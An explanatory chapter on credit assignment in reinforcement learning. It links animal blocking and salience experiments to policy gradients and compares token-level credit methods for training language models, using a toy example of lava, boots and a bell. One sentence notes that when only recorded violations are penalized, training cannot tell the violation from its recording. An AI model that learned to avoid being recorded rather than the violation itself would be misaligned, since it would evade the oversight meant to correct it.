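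The delta rule is not a complete theory of blocking. Mackintosh proposed instead that animals stop attending to signals that predict the outcome less well than others do. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has several causes. They also describe how an animal that has often met a signal with no consequence learns more slowly when a shock later follows it. The basic delta rule does not predict this, because a weight of 0 and an outcome of 0 give no error, so the harmless meetings should not affect later learning.

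### Blocking in a policy gradient

The lava policy shows a weaker form of blocking. Suppose training with lava alone has brought the lava weight to −4, so the agent enters with probability p ≈ 0.018, and a red light then appears over every pool of lava. On average, each passage now lowers each weight by only p(1 − p), or about 0.018, so the light gains blame slowly.

Following the average update with α = 1, the light's weight is about −0.76 after 100 passages with both features, so the agent enters a safe passage with a red light with probability 0.32. An agent that had met lava and light together from the start would enter with probability 0.07 after the same 100 passages. After 1,000 passages, the agent that learned about lava first enters with probability of about 0.14. Learning about the lava first delays blame on the light but does not prevent it. Under the delta rule, learning stops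 when the error reaches 0, but a policy gradient keeps pushing both weights down as long as the agent sometimes enters.

### Salience

The salience of a feature is how strongly the network represents it, and so how fast its weight changes. In the lava policy, the size of the input plays this part. Suppose that a bright lamp gives the light's input a value of 2 when it is on, while lava keeps the value 1. One penalty for entering, starting from weights of 0, gives

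Δθ = 1 × (−1) × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1).

With the light alone, the sum inside the logistic function is now 2 × (−1) = −2, and the chance of entering is 0.12. With lava alone, the sum is −0.5, and the chance is 0.38. The light lowers the sum four times as much as the lava does, because its larger input produced a larger change in its weight and also multiplies that weight when the policy chooses.

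The delta rule divides the penalty in the same proportion. Its weights end at (−0.2, −0.4), so the lava contributes −0.2 to the predicted penalty and the light contributes 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. Physical danger doesn't affect this split, but recording brightness on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 moves blame from the lava to the light.

Kamin found a similar effect with signals of different strength. After eight trials with a light and a faint 50-decibel noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, so the rats had learned almost nothing about the noise. After 16 trials with the light and a louder 80-decibel noise, they had learned about both, with ratios of 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise.

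When Kamin raised the shock to 4 mA, the faint noise alone also stopped the rats almost completely. He argued that animals learn about every signal so fast with a strong shock that no signal has time to block the others. Under the delta rule, the faint noise could still get only a small share of the blame, but with a very strong shock that share would be enough to stop a rat from pressing. The ratios can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they can't fall below 0.

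### When the kind of punishment matters

In the delta rule, a feature's salience is the same for every penalty. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested rats with two different punishments and found that a feature's salience depended on the punishment. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) is the fullest account of the experiment and its later versions.

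The rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a sound. Garcia and Koelling then shocked some rats on the feet and made others ill with lithium or radiation. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and sound. The shocked rats avoided the light and sound much more than the taste, and the sick rats did the reverse.

With equal saliences, the delta rule predicts that taste and light would share the blame equally after either punishment. If taste were always more salient, both groups would blame it more than light. If illness were the stronger punishment, the sick rats would learn more about both signals, but which signal they blamed more would not change. Domjan makes this argument from the crossover in the results. To reproduce the crossover, the rule needs a separate salience for each pairing of a signal with a punishment.

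The original experiment had no control groups, so it could not rule out that a recent shock had simply made rats more wary of lights and sounds in general. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that shock and illness do have such effects, but only for a short time. They then gave each rat a single trial with either a light or a taste, followed by shock or illness, and gave it the other punishment a day later. By the time of the test several days later, all the punished rats had experienced both punishments. The rats almost completely avoided a light paired with shock and a taste paired with illness, but showed no sign of learning the other two pairings.

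Garcia (1981) describes the same crossover with food pellets, where shock made rats avoid a pellet size and illness made them avoid a taste. Gemberling and Domjan found it in one-day-old rat pups, using the feel of cardboard instead of light, so rats need little experience to learn this way. However, Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the complete effect.

An artificial agent usually receives its penalty as a single number. A −1 for a burn and a −1 for a poisoned meal are identical, so the penalty itself can't direct blame to one kind of feature. But in a network, a feature can affect some actions more than others, and the policy gradient changes weights in proportion to those effects. The agent could therefore blame mainly colours for a penalty on one action and mainly shapes for a penalty on another. This follows from the formula. The experiments on rats don't test it, but they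 do show that a learner can have strong tendencies to blame some features over others before its first penalty. In a neural network, such tendencies come from the architecture and from earlier training.

### Which features maze agents learn to pursue

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured such dispositions in 298 agents. Each agent saw an image of a small maze and had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The goal never changed within a stage of training, so its colour and shape were perfectly correlated during that stage, as lava and light are in the passage.

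Twelve agents each trained on a different goal, one for every combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent for a second stage on one of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. The remaining 190 agents had one or two stages in which some mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward. Every stage lasted 3 million steps and used Proximal Policy Optimization.

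The test mazes contained two objects and no reward. Counting one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal, there were 24 possible objects and so 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The choices were consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to give each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how well an agent's choices in some pairs predict its choices in others, not how well anyone could predict them from the agent's training.

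The 108 agents without distractors showed how credit had been split between the two features of a goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects and only weakly for diamonds. Red was paired with the same reward in both cases, but its share of the credit depended on the shape that appeared with it, as in overshadowing. Black, also the wall colour, had the least influence.

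Agents often kept what they had learned in the first stage after training in the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent that already pursued red objects learned little about crosses when trained on a red cross. This resembles blocking, with a reward in place of a shock. Some agents also did not get worse at the start of such a second stage, because what they had already learned led them to the new goal.

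### Predicting choices from the training history

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents each agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each object is a list φ of ten numbers, one per feature, with 1 for the object's colour and shape and 0 for the rest. The object's value to the agent is v = φ·Sw, and σ(v) is the probability that the agent goes to the object when no other is available. S is a table of saliences. Its diagonal entries make some features stronger than others, and its other entries let training on one feature change the value of another.

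The model treats training on a goal as gradient ascent on the probability of reaching it, plus an entropy term with weight τ that keeps the probability below 1. The gradient is

(1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ.

The factors before Sᵀφ are single numbers, so they affect only how far w moves. The direction is always Sᵀφ, which depends on the features of the goal and their saliences. The movement stops at v = 1/τ, and the end point is

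w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ,

where w₀ holds the numbers at the start of the stage. Many combinations of numbers give the goal the value 1/τ, and together they form a flat surface. The formula moves w to the closest point on that surface, which is a projection. A second stage projects the result again, onto the surface for the new goal.

The bracketed numerator serves as the prediction error. It is the difference between the final value and the value the agent already gives the goal. If all saliences equal 1 and r replaces 1/τ, the formula gives the same result as the delta rule after many repetitions of one situation. With w₀ = (0, 0) and r = −1, that result is (−0.5, −0.5). With w₀ = (−1, 0), the numerator is 0, so nothing changes.

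Brown and Young fitted S to the choices of all 298 agents. When w starts at 0, their fitted saliences give the following values, as fractions of 1/τ.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between crosses and diamonds. In the third row, the agent starts the second stage with a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42 for a red cross, so only 0.58 remains to be learned. Red gains part of that 0.58 and ends up stronger than after training on either goal alone. The cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67, and the diamond keeps nearly all of its value.

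Given only an agent's training history, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or in 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both percentages are for the agents used to fit the model. To test it on other agents, they measured the distance between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. The distance was 0.151 for the agents used in fitting and 0.153 for held-out agents, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome the same probability. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted those with two stages fairly well, with a distance of 0.185.

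The order of the stages added little to the model's predictions on average, less than the examples suggest. A version of the model that treated both stages as simultaneous had a distance of 0.153 on the full data, almost the same as the proposed model. A version that considered only the last stage was clearly worse, at 0.204, so an agent's earlier goals do help to predict its choices.

All the agents had the same kind of network and learned in the same kind of maze, with one training run for each history. The preference for shape probably comes from the network, since earlier studies found the same preference in image classifiers with similar networks. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it can't describe an agent that values red crosses but not red objects or crosses in general.

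### From rewards to penalties

None of these agents received a penalty for touching an object. The penalty of 0.1 per step was the same whatever the maze contained, so it could teach an agent to hurry but not to avoid a colour. The experiment is therefore evidence about how features share credit for a reward.

The same algebra applies to penalties. If reaching an object brings −1 instead of +1, the first factor of the gradient becomes (−1 − τv), and the movement stops at v = −1/τ. The direction is still Sᵀφ, so starting from 0, the features divide the blame in the same proportions as they would divide credit. A penalty for touching red crosses would fall about two thirds on the cross and one third on red.

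The claim that real agents would behave this way is an inference. An agent that earns a reward at its goal returns there throughout training, while a punished agent soon stays away from where it was punished. The punished agent's weights may therefore stop changing far short of the formula's end point. For the same reason, early blame might last longer than early preferences, but Brown and Young's data can't show this.

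### Gradient starvation

Blocking needs two phases of training, but something similar can happen within one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analyzes a classifier trained on labelled examples, without rewards. One feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network learns the frequent feature first. Once that feature is enough to classify the examples correctly, those examples produce almost no gradient, and the network learns the rarer feature much more slowly.

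The same problem can arise in the lava passage. Suppose steam hides the lava from the agent's camera in half of the dangerous passages, while the red light is always visible. Half of the penalties then come with x = (1, 1) and half with x = (0, 1). The delta rule pushes the light's weight to −1, because the light is the only visible feature that can account for the penalty when x = (0, 1). Lava's weight must then be 0 to fit the penalties with x = (1, 1). The light takes all the blame because it is the more reliable visible sign of danger, even though only the lava causes harm.

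Under the policy gradient, the lava would keep any blame it received early in training, because a penalty for entering never raises the weight of a visible feature. It would receive less and less new blame as the agent learned to stop at red lights.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can determine whether a network uses one feature or both. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When horizontal position alone could not separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made horizontal position sufficient, the network ignored vertical position. This experiment, too, trained a classifier on labels, but the factor p(1 − p) in the lava policy suggests that penalties can have the same effect, because that factor also shrinks when one feature is enough to stop the agent.

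### Why more of the same data does not help

If lava and light have the same value in every training passage, the predicted reward is

w1·x1 + w2·x2 = (w1 + w2)·x1.

Only the sum of the two weights affects the prediction, so weights of (−1, 0), (0, −1), (−0.5, −0.5) and (3, −4) all make the same prediction in every passage. The penalties fix the sum at −1, which gives one equation for two unknowns. More passages of the same kinds would only repeat that equation, so they can't determine the individual weights.

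The delta rule still ends at one particular pair of weights. The penalties determine their sum, and each update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference left by earlier training is preserved. If earlier training left the weights at (0, −0.6), they end at (−0.2, −0.8), and the agent blames the light four times as much as the lava. Similarly, in Brown and Young's model, training on a goal changes w only along Sᵀφ, leaving the component of w perpendicular to that direction unchanged.

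A more sophisticated learner that uses Bayes' rule to judge whether the lava or the light causes the penalty has the same problem. Every training observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, so training doesn't change the odds between them. Likewise, if only recorded violations are penalized, the penalized cases don't show whether the violation or the recording caused the penalty, because every one involves both.

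The argument requires a perfect correlation. Suppose the light is broken in one lava passage out of 100, and the agent enters all of them. Under the delta rule with α = 0.25, the weights first settle near (−0.5, −0.5). After each passage with a broken light, the ordinary passages restore the sum of the weights to −1, and the net effect is to move an eighth of the light's remaining blame to the lava. Raising the light's weight from −0.5 to above −0.05 takes 18 passages with a broken light, or about 1,800 lava passages in all, because the passages with a working light contain no information about which feature is to blame.

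## Placing the penalty on the steps that earned it

The lava passage has one action per episode, so its penalty can only apply to that action. Most tasks have many actions per episode. When a penalty also applies to steps that did not cause it, the policy may learn to avoid the features of those steps too.

### One penalty for the episode or one for each step

Suppose an agent makes three choices in a row. It puts on heatproof boots or leaves them off, rings a bell or doesn't, and then enters a lava passage or goes round it. It receives −1 if it enters without boots and 0 otherwise, so the bell makes no difference to the reward. The agent picks each option with probability one half. In one episode it leaves the boots off, rings the bell and enters the passage.

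The simplest policy gradient gives all three actions the whole −1, as basic GRPO does with the tokens of an answer. The effect on the bell's weight cancels out over many episodes, because the agent fails just as often without ringing it, but this takes time. If each choice has its own weight and the learning rate α is small, the agent fails about 25 times in 100 episodes, and each failure moves the bell's weight up or down by 0.5α. These moves typically add up to 2.5α in a random direction, while the weight for leaving the boots falls steadily by about 12.5α. Every irrelevant step adds such noise, and a language model's answer can have thousands of steps.

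Many algorithms reduce the noise by discounting, which gives an action less credit the longer it came before the reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action 500 steps before the penalty receives less than 1% of it. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) describes discounting as a heuristic that lowers noise by suppressing long-term dependencies. An agent that left its boots behind at the start of a long walk and got burned at the end would learn almost nothing about the choice to leave the boots.

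People can also grade each step, or a second network can learn to do so. *ACPO* (Xie, You et al., 2026) notes that step-level labels are expensive and that a separate network adds memory and computation. These drawbacks have led to methods that divide the penalty among the steps automatically. Gradient-based methods differentiate a prediction of the outcome with respect to each step, while counterfactual methods compare the outcome with what would have followed a different action.

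### Gradients of a predicted outcome

A gradient-based method needs a differentiable function F that predicts the outcome from the steps. The plain gradient gives step t the credit

∂F/∂a_t,

which is the rate at which the prediction changes with that step, measured at what the agent actually did.

In the example, let a1 be 1 if the agent left the boots, a2 be 1 if it rang the bell, and a3 be 1 if it entered, with each 0 otherwise. A correct predictor is F = −a1·a3. At (1, 1, 1) its gradients are −1, 0 and −1. Ringing the bell therefore gets no blame, but the credits add up to −2, twice the actual penalty.

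Plain gradients can also fail to blame the mistakes that caused a penalty. Suppose either of two mistakes is enough for the penalty, so F = −min(1, a1 + a2). If the agent makes both, a small change in either one leaves the prediction at −1, so both gradients are 0 and neither mistake gets any blame.

Integrated gradients avoid both problems by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input b to the actual input a. For a straight path, the credit is

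IG_t = (a_t − b_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + u(a − b))/∂a_t du.

The credits always add up to F(a) − F(b). With b = (0, 0, 0), the slope of −a1·a3 with respect to a1 is −u at a fraction u of the way along the path, so it averages −0.5. The three steps therefore get credits of −0.5, 0 and −0.5. In the example with two mistakes, each slope is −1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each mistake gets −0.5.

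The result depends on the path. If a1 changes from 0 to 1 before a3 changes, the slope for a1 is 0 throughout its change because a3 is still 0, so entering gets the whole −1 and leaving the boots gets nothing. In *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) argue that an episode supplies a natural path, since it records how the situation changed from step to step. They used this path to divide a team's predicted future reward among its members in the game StarCraft II. An earlier method, RUDDER, had used a straight line to an input of all zeros, which ignores how situations change during an episode. The credits add up to the correct total on either path, so the total can't show which division is right.

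### Credit from a reward model

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, apply gradient credit to language models that answer open-ended requests. No program can check such answers, so a reward model, a separate network, gives each complete answer a score. GRPO turns the scores into an advantage A for each answer. The method, called DATC, then divides A among the tokens:

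1. It differentiates the score with respect to every token of the answer, in one backward pass through the reward model. A written token is a discrete choice and has no slope. For this calculation only, DATC therefore treats each position as a mixture of all possible tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The result g_t lists how the score would change with each token's logit at position t.
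2. It finds the direction k_t in which the logits must move to make the written token more likely. This is the gradient of the token's log-probability, as in the policy gradient.
3. It calculates the inner product d_t = g_t · k_t. If d_t is positive, making the written token more likely should raise the score.
4. It gives the token the weight w_t = T · softmax(A·d_t/τ), where T is the number of tokens, the softmax runs over all positions in the answer, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. The token's advantage is A·w_t.

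The weights average 1, so the answer as a whole keeps its advantage. In the main experiments, DATC raised τ where necessary to keep every weight between 0.25 and 4.

For a failed answer, A is negative, so the tokens with the lowest d_t get the largest weights. If A = −1, τ = 1 and three tokens have d = (0.5, 0, −0.5), their weights are 0.56, 0.92 and 1.52. The third token gets the heaviest penalty, and making it less likely should raise the score. DATC changes the size of a token's advantage but never its sign, so the first token also gets a penalty, even though making it more likely should raise the score.

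Hu and colleagues trained two models, starting from both the base version of each and a version already trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers on two sets of requests, AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
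| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

DATC scored higher in every case and used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. But for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the gains were smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's three runs (1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.4 on Arena-Hard).

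Two control experiments on the base Qwen model show that the gain depends on where the weights fall, not only on their being unequal. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights within each answer, the AlpacaEval score fell to 32.6, below plain GRPO. When they kept the sizes of the vectors g_t and k_t but ignored the angle between them, the score fell to 1.5, below the untrained model's 6.7.

In one example from training, a model had named Google as the search engine that fitted a few initials, without enough evidence, and DATC put a large share of the penalty on the word "Google". The paper's examples were selected, so they illustrate the method more than they test it.

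DATC's formal guarantee is limited to small updates, for which its weights should raise the reward model's score at least as much as equal weights do. The proof assumes that logits at different positions are independent, but in a real network all positions share parameters, so a penalty on one token also changes the logits at other positions.

### Credit from influence on the final answer

When a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong, its verdict has no gradient. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAR, a method that instead measures how much each token of the reasoning affects the model's own probabilities for the final answer.

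OAR has two versions. OAR-P replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how much the distribution of answer probabilities changes, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It needs one extra calculation per token. OAR-G approximates the result with a gradient. It adds a little random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, and measures how much the answer probabilities change. It then differentiates that change with respect to each embedding e_t and scores the token |g_t · e_t|, where g_t is now this gradient.

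OAR rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each answer. It shrinks the weights of tokens that score below a threshold and enlarges the weights of those above it, then rescales all weights to average 1. With a threshold of 0.4 and the paper's boosting strength of 2, scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 1 give weights of 0.5, 2 and 3 before the final rescaling.

The table shows the average of eight scores from five collections of mathematics problems.

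| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| GRPO with random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| GRPO with more credit for high-entropy tokens | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 |

On the 2025 AIME competition, the general Qwen model solved 9.4% of problems at the first attempt after GRPO and 12.2% after OAR-P. A training update took 4.2 times as long with OAR-P as with GRPO, and 1.4 times as long with OAR-G, which kept most of the gain. With a threshold of 0.7, OAR did slightly worse than GRPO. With no threshold, OAR only boosted tokens, and training became unstable or collapsed.

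To check the scores, Li, Kang and colleagues replaced single tokens in 500 answers with the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution. If the result changed from right to wrong, they counted the token as a cause. Both versions of OAR ranked these tokens much higher than entropy did. But the test used only correct answers, so it doesn't show that OAR can find the mistake in a wrong one.

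The difference matters because OAR's score has no sign, so it can't show that an influential token was wrong. In the earlier example about odd primes, blanking out part of the correct list could change the final answer as much as blanking out the faulty selection, so OAR could increase the penalty on both. A low score does show that a token hardly mattered. If a token's KL score is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that blanking it out changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1.

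### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Counterfactual methods compare the action taken with the other actions available. Meulemans and colleagues built a family of such methods called COCOA. If an agent takes action a in situation s and an outcome u follows at some later step, the contribution of a to u is

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1.

COCOA measures how much action a in state s contributes to outcome u as P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1. The first probability assumes that the agent takes a, and the second averages over its usual choices. A positive value means that a makes u more likely. COCOA multiplies this contribution by the reward that came with u. By Bayes' rule, the contribution also equals P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1, so a program can learn it from ordinary episodes by predicting, from the outcome, which action the agent had taken.

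In the boots example, let u be the reward of −1. From the start, the agent receives this reward with probability 0.25, which rises to 0.5 if it leaves the boots behind. Leaving them has a contribution of 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1 and gets a credit of 1 × (−1) = −1. Without boots, the chance of the penalty is 0.5 whether or not the agent rings the bell, so the bell's contribution is 0. Entering brings the penalty immediately, so it gets −1 directly.

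An earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, measured how much each action contributed to reaching the state where the reward came. Meulemans and colleagues found that this makes irrelevant actions look important. Suppose the agent's observation at the passage records whether the bell has rung. If it shows that the bell has rung, the agent must have rung it, so P(a | s, u) is 1. The bell's contribution is then 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, so it now gets the full −1.

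They prove that this happens to every action if each sequence of actions leads to a different state. Credit for states then gives exactly the same update as one penalty for the whole episode. A policy needs detailed observations to act well, but when observations are detailed enough, almost every action changes them. This is true of camera images, and of any language model's answer if the state is all the text written so far.

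One test used a branching environment where the number of paths to the same state could be varied. When no paths met, credit for reaching states was as noisy as the ordinary policy gradient, and it became less noisy as more paths overlapped. Credit for obtaining rewards had the least noise. In another test, an agent had to pick up a key and later open a door for a reward. COCOA continued to do well as the distance between key and door grew, while Hindsight Credit Assignment and other methods got worse. Neither experiment tested penalties separately from other rewards.

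Assigning credit by the reward's value alone doesn't distinguish between different objects that bring the same reward. COCOA can instead use a learned description of the object that produced the reward. This description should distinguish lava from a falling rock without also recording the bell.

### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) starts with a case where average rewards can't distinguish skill from luck. An agent's first action leads either to a skill branch, where its last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, or to a luck branch, where a coin toss decides. If the agent acts at random, the average reward is 0.5 on both branches, so the first action has an advantage of 0 either way. Yet a reward received on the skill branch depended on the agent's choices, while on the luck branch the last action had no effect.

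Their method looks at one recorded episode and recalculates it with some actions redrawn. Let f(Z) be the observed outcome minus the average outcome when the agent redraws the actions in the set Z. Chance events stay as they were wherever the episode still follows its original course. The credit for step t is its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result:

ϕ_t = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] · [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)],

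where the sum runs over all sets Z of other steps. This averages the effect of redrawing step t over every order in which one could redraw the steps.

In the failed episode with the boots, redrawing only the first choice, to leave the boots, raises the average outcome from −1 to −0.5, so that choice contributed −0.5. If the choice to enter has already been redrawn, redrawing the boots choice as well raises the average from −0.5 to −0.25, a contribution of −0.25. The credit for leaving the boots is the average of these two contributions, −0.375. Entering also gets −0.375, and the bell gets 0. The credits add up to −0.75, which is this episode's outcome of −1 minus the policy's average of −0.25.

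Shapley values also work when either of two mistakes is enough to cause the penalty. Correcting only one changes nothing, so a method that corrects one mistake at a time would blame neither. The Shapley calculation includes cases where the agent has already redrawn one of them, so both get some blame.

Detail in the state causes some trouble here too. If the agent's observation records whether the bell was rung, not ringing it puts the agent in a new situation, and the method samples the choice at the passage again. The bell then gets about −0.10 in this failed episode and +0.10 in the matching episode where the agent rings it and goes round. These errors average out, but they are noise that the method should remove.

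Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits changes neither the best policy nor the average policy gradient. Their method therefore reduces noise without changing the average update, as does COCOA if its contributions are exact. DATC and OAR change the average update because they only keep the total weight within each answer fixed. In tests designed to make credit assignment hard, Li, Lee and Bareinboim report that their method needed fewer episodes than earlier ones, some of which never learned the task. The method has to continue an episode from a changed point, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

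### Starting again from a shared prefix

A language model's state is only text, so it can easily continue from a changed point. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use this to study failed answers in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. They have the model write its reasoning in separate steps. When an answer fails, their method, SRPO, prompts the model to locate its first mistake and keeps the text before it. The model then writes several new continuations from that point, and a program grades each one.

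SRPO calculates advantages within this group as GRPO does, but applies them only to the new text. All the continuations share a beginning, so differences in their rewards can only come from what follows. The model also trains on an ordinary group of complete answers in the same update.

In the boots example, suppose the agent restarts just before the bell, without boots, and four continuations cover every combination of ringing the bell or not and entering or going round. The two that enter get a reward of −1 and an advantage of −1, while the two that go round get a reward of 0 and an advantage of +1. The agent rings the bell in one continuation of each kind, so the advantages for ringing sum to 0, while entering has an advantage of −1 both times. Leaving the boots gets no update from this group because it happened before the restart.

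The choice of restart point matters a great deal. Samanta and colleagues analyse a simplified algorithm that can perfectly identify states where a better action exists. If the policy reaches such states with probability p, restarting only from them multiplies the number of samples needed by p² and the guaranteed improvement per round by about 1/p. With p = 0.1, the algorithm needs a hundredth of the samples. In practice the model has to find its own mistakes, and it corrected nearly twice as many answers when the retained text was free of errors as when it already contained one.

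Samanta and colleagues report that SRPO did better than GRPO on a set of ten reasoning benchmarks. On programming tasks, it learned two to three times as fast as both GRPO and a version that restarted at a random step. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing where to restart. If the model restarts after its real mistake, most continuations fail whatever it writes, so penalties can again fall on sound steps.

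The table lists the credit each method gives in the failed episode. For the reset, the credit is the average advantage of the continuations that contain the action.

| Method | Leaving the boots | Ringing the bell | Entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for every step | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain gradient | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to a state that records the bell | −1 | −1 | −1 |
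| COCOA, contribution to the reward | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Counterfactual Shapley | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Reset before the bell | none | 0 | −1 |

The differences in scale matter less than the zeros, since a designer can correct for scale by adjusting the learning rate. Both gradient rows depend on having the correct predictor, F = −a1·a3.

### Which tokens in a failed answer should take the penalty

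Some methods assign the penalty for a failed answer using the model's own token probabilities, without reward-model gradients or new continuations. They differ in which tokens they penalize.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, reduce the credit of sensitive tokens. They took 400 answers to mathematics problems and recalculated the probability of every token after adding an instruction that extravagantly praised the solution, then after adding one that condemned it. Among tokens whose probabilities changed noticeably under both instructions, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. Praise and condemnation should have moved them in opposite directions if the changes revealed which tokens were responsible for the result. Large changes were common for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and mathematical operators hardly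 changed.

Their method, CSCR, takes the larger of a token's two changes in log-probability as its sensitivity s. Tokens with s below 0.05 keep a weight of 1, and the others get

w = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05))).

A token with s = 0.15 has a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1. It applies the same weights to right and wrong answers, so a "Therefore" gets less reward in a right answer and less penalty in a wrong one. Average accuracy over five sets of competition problems rose from 49.0% with GRPO to 53.7% with CSCR for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 71.2% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B.

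The control experiments make the reason for this gain less clear. Increasing the weights of the same tokens by the same modest amount also beat GRPO, though by less than reducing them did. Larger reductions made training collapse. The tokens may carry little information about the mistake, but the model still needs some training on them to write coherent text. CSCR's sensitivity measures a token's response to praise or criticism of the solution, while OAR's measures the token's effect on the final answer, so reducing the weights of tokens with high sensitivity in the first sense doesn't contradict boosting those with high sensitivity in the second.

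Xie and colleagues use the model's confidence to place the penalty instead. They paired right and wrong answers to the same AIME problems and marked the first real error in each wrong one. Before the error, the model was about equally uncertain in both answers. Afterward, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose in the wrong answers and stayed fairly steady in the right ones. They conclude that uncertain tokens in a failed answer are often consequences of an earlier mistake, so their method, ACPO, puts more of the penalty on confident tokens. In a failed answer, a token's weight is roughly three times the probability of the model's top choice at that position, so a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 2.85 and a probability of 0.4 gives 1.2. In a successful answer, uncertain tokens get the larger weights.

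This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that penalties work faster on high-entropy tokens, because the push on a token's logit also contains the factor 1 − π. If the model wrote its top choice, ACPO's push is proportional to 3π(1 − π), which is 0.03 at π = 0.99, 0.75 at π = 0.5 and 0.48 at π = 0.2. With equal weights, the pushes would be 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. ACPO therefore pushes hardest on tokens of middling confidence instead of the least certain ones, and nearly certain tokens still change little.

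The rise in entropy supports reducing the penalty after the first error, but it doesn't show that confident tokens caused the error. ACPO also gives a large weight to every correct, confident step before the error. Xie and colleagues report that ACPO outperforms other methods in mathematics and programming, including on AIME 2025.

DATC and OAR have better evidence that their placement matters, because randomly placed weights removed the benefit. CSCR's closest control is evidence against this, since an opposite change in the weights also helped. Only DATC uses a score that can distinguish a harmful token from an important or uncertain one, and its control without direction failed completely. But all four methods change the weights in both successful and failed answers, so a higher benchmark score alone doesn't show that they placed penalties better.

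### Blame that step credit cannot settle

A gradient shows what the predictor responds to, which may not be what caused the penalty. Suppose the agent in the predictor's training data rang the bell in every episode where it left the boots behind, and in no others. Then F = −a2·a3 fits every example as well as F = −a1·a3. If the predictor learned F = −a2·a3, integrated gradients for the failed episode give 0 for the boots, −0.5 for the bell and −0.5 for entering. The calculation is correct and the credits add up to the penalty, but the blame assigned to the bell should go to the boots. If the agent could restart the episode and not ring the bell, it would still get burned.

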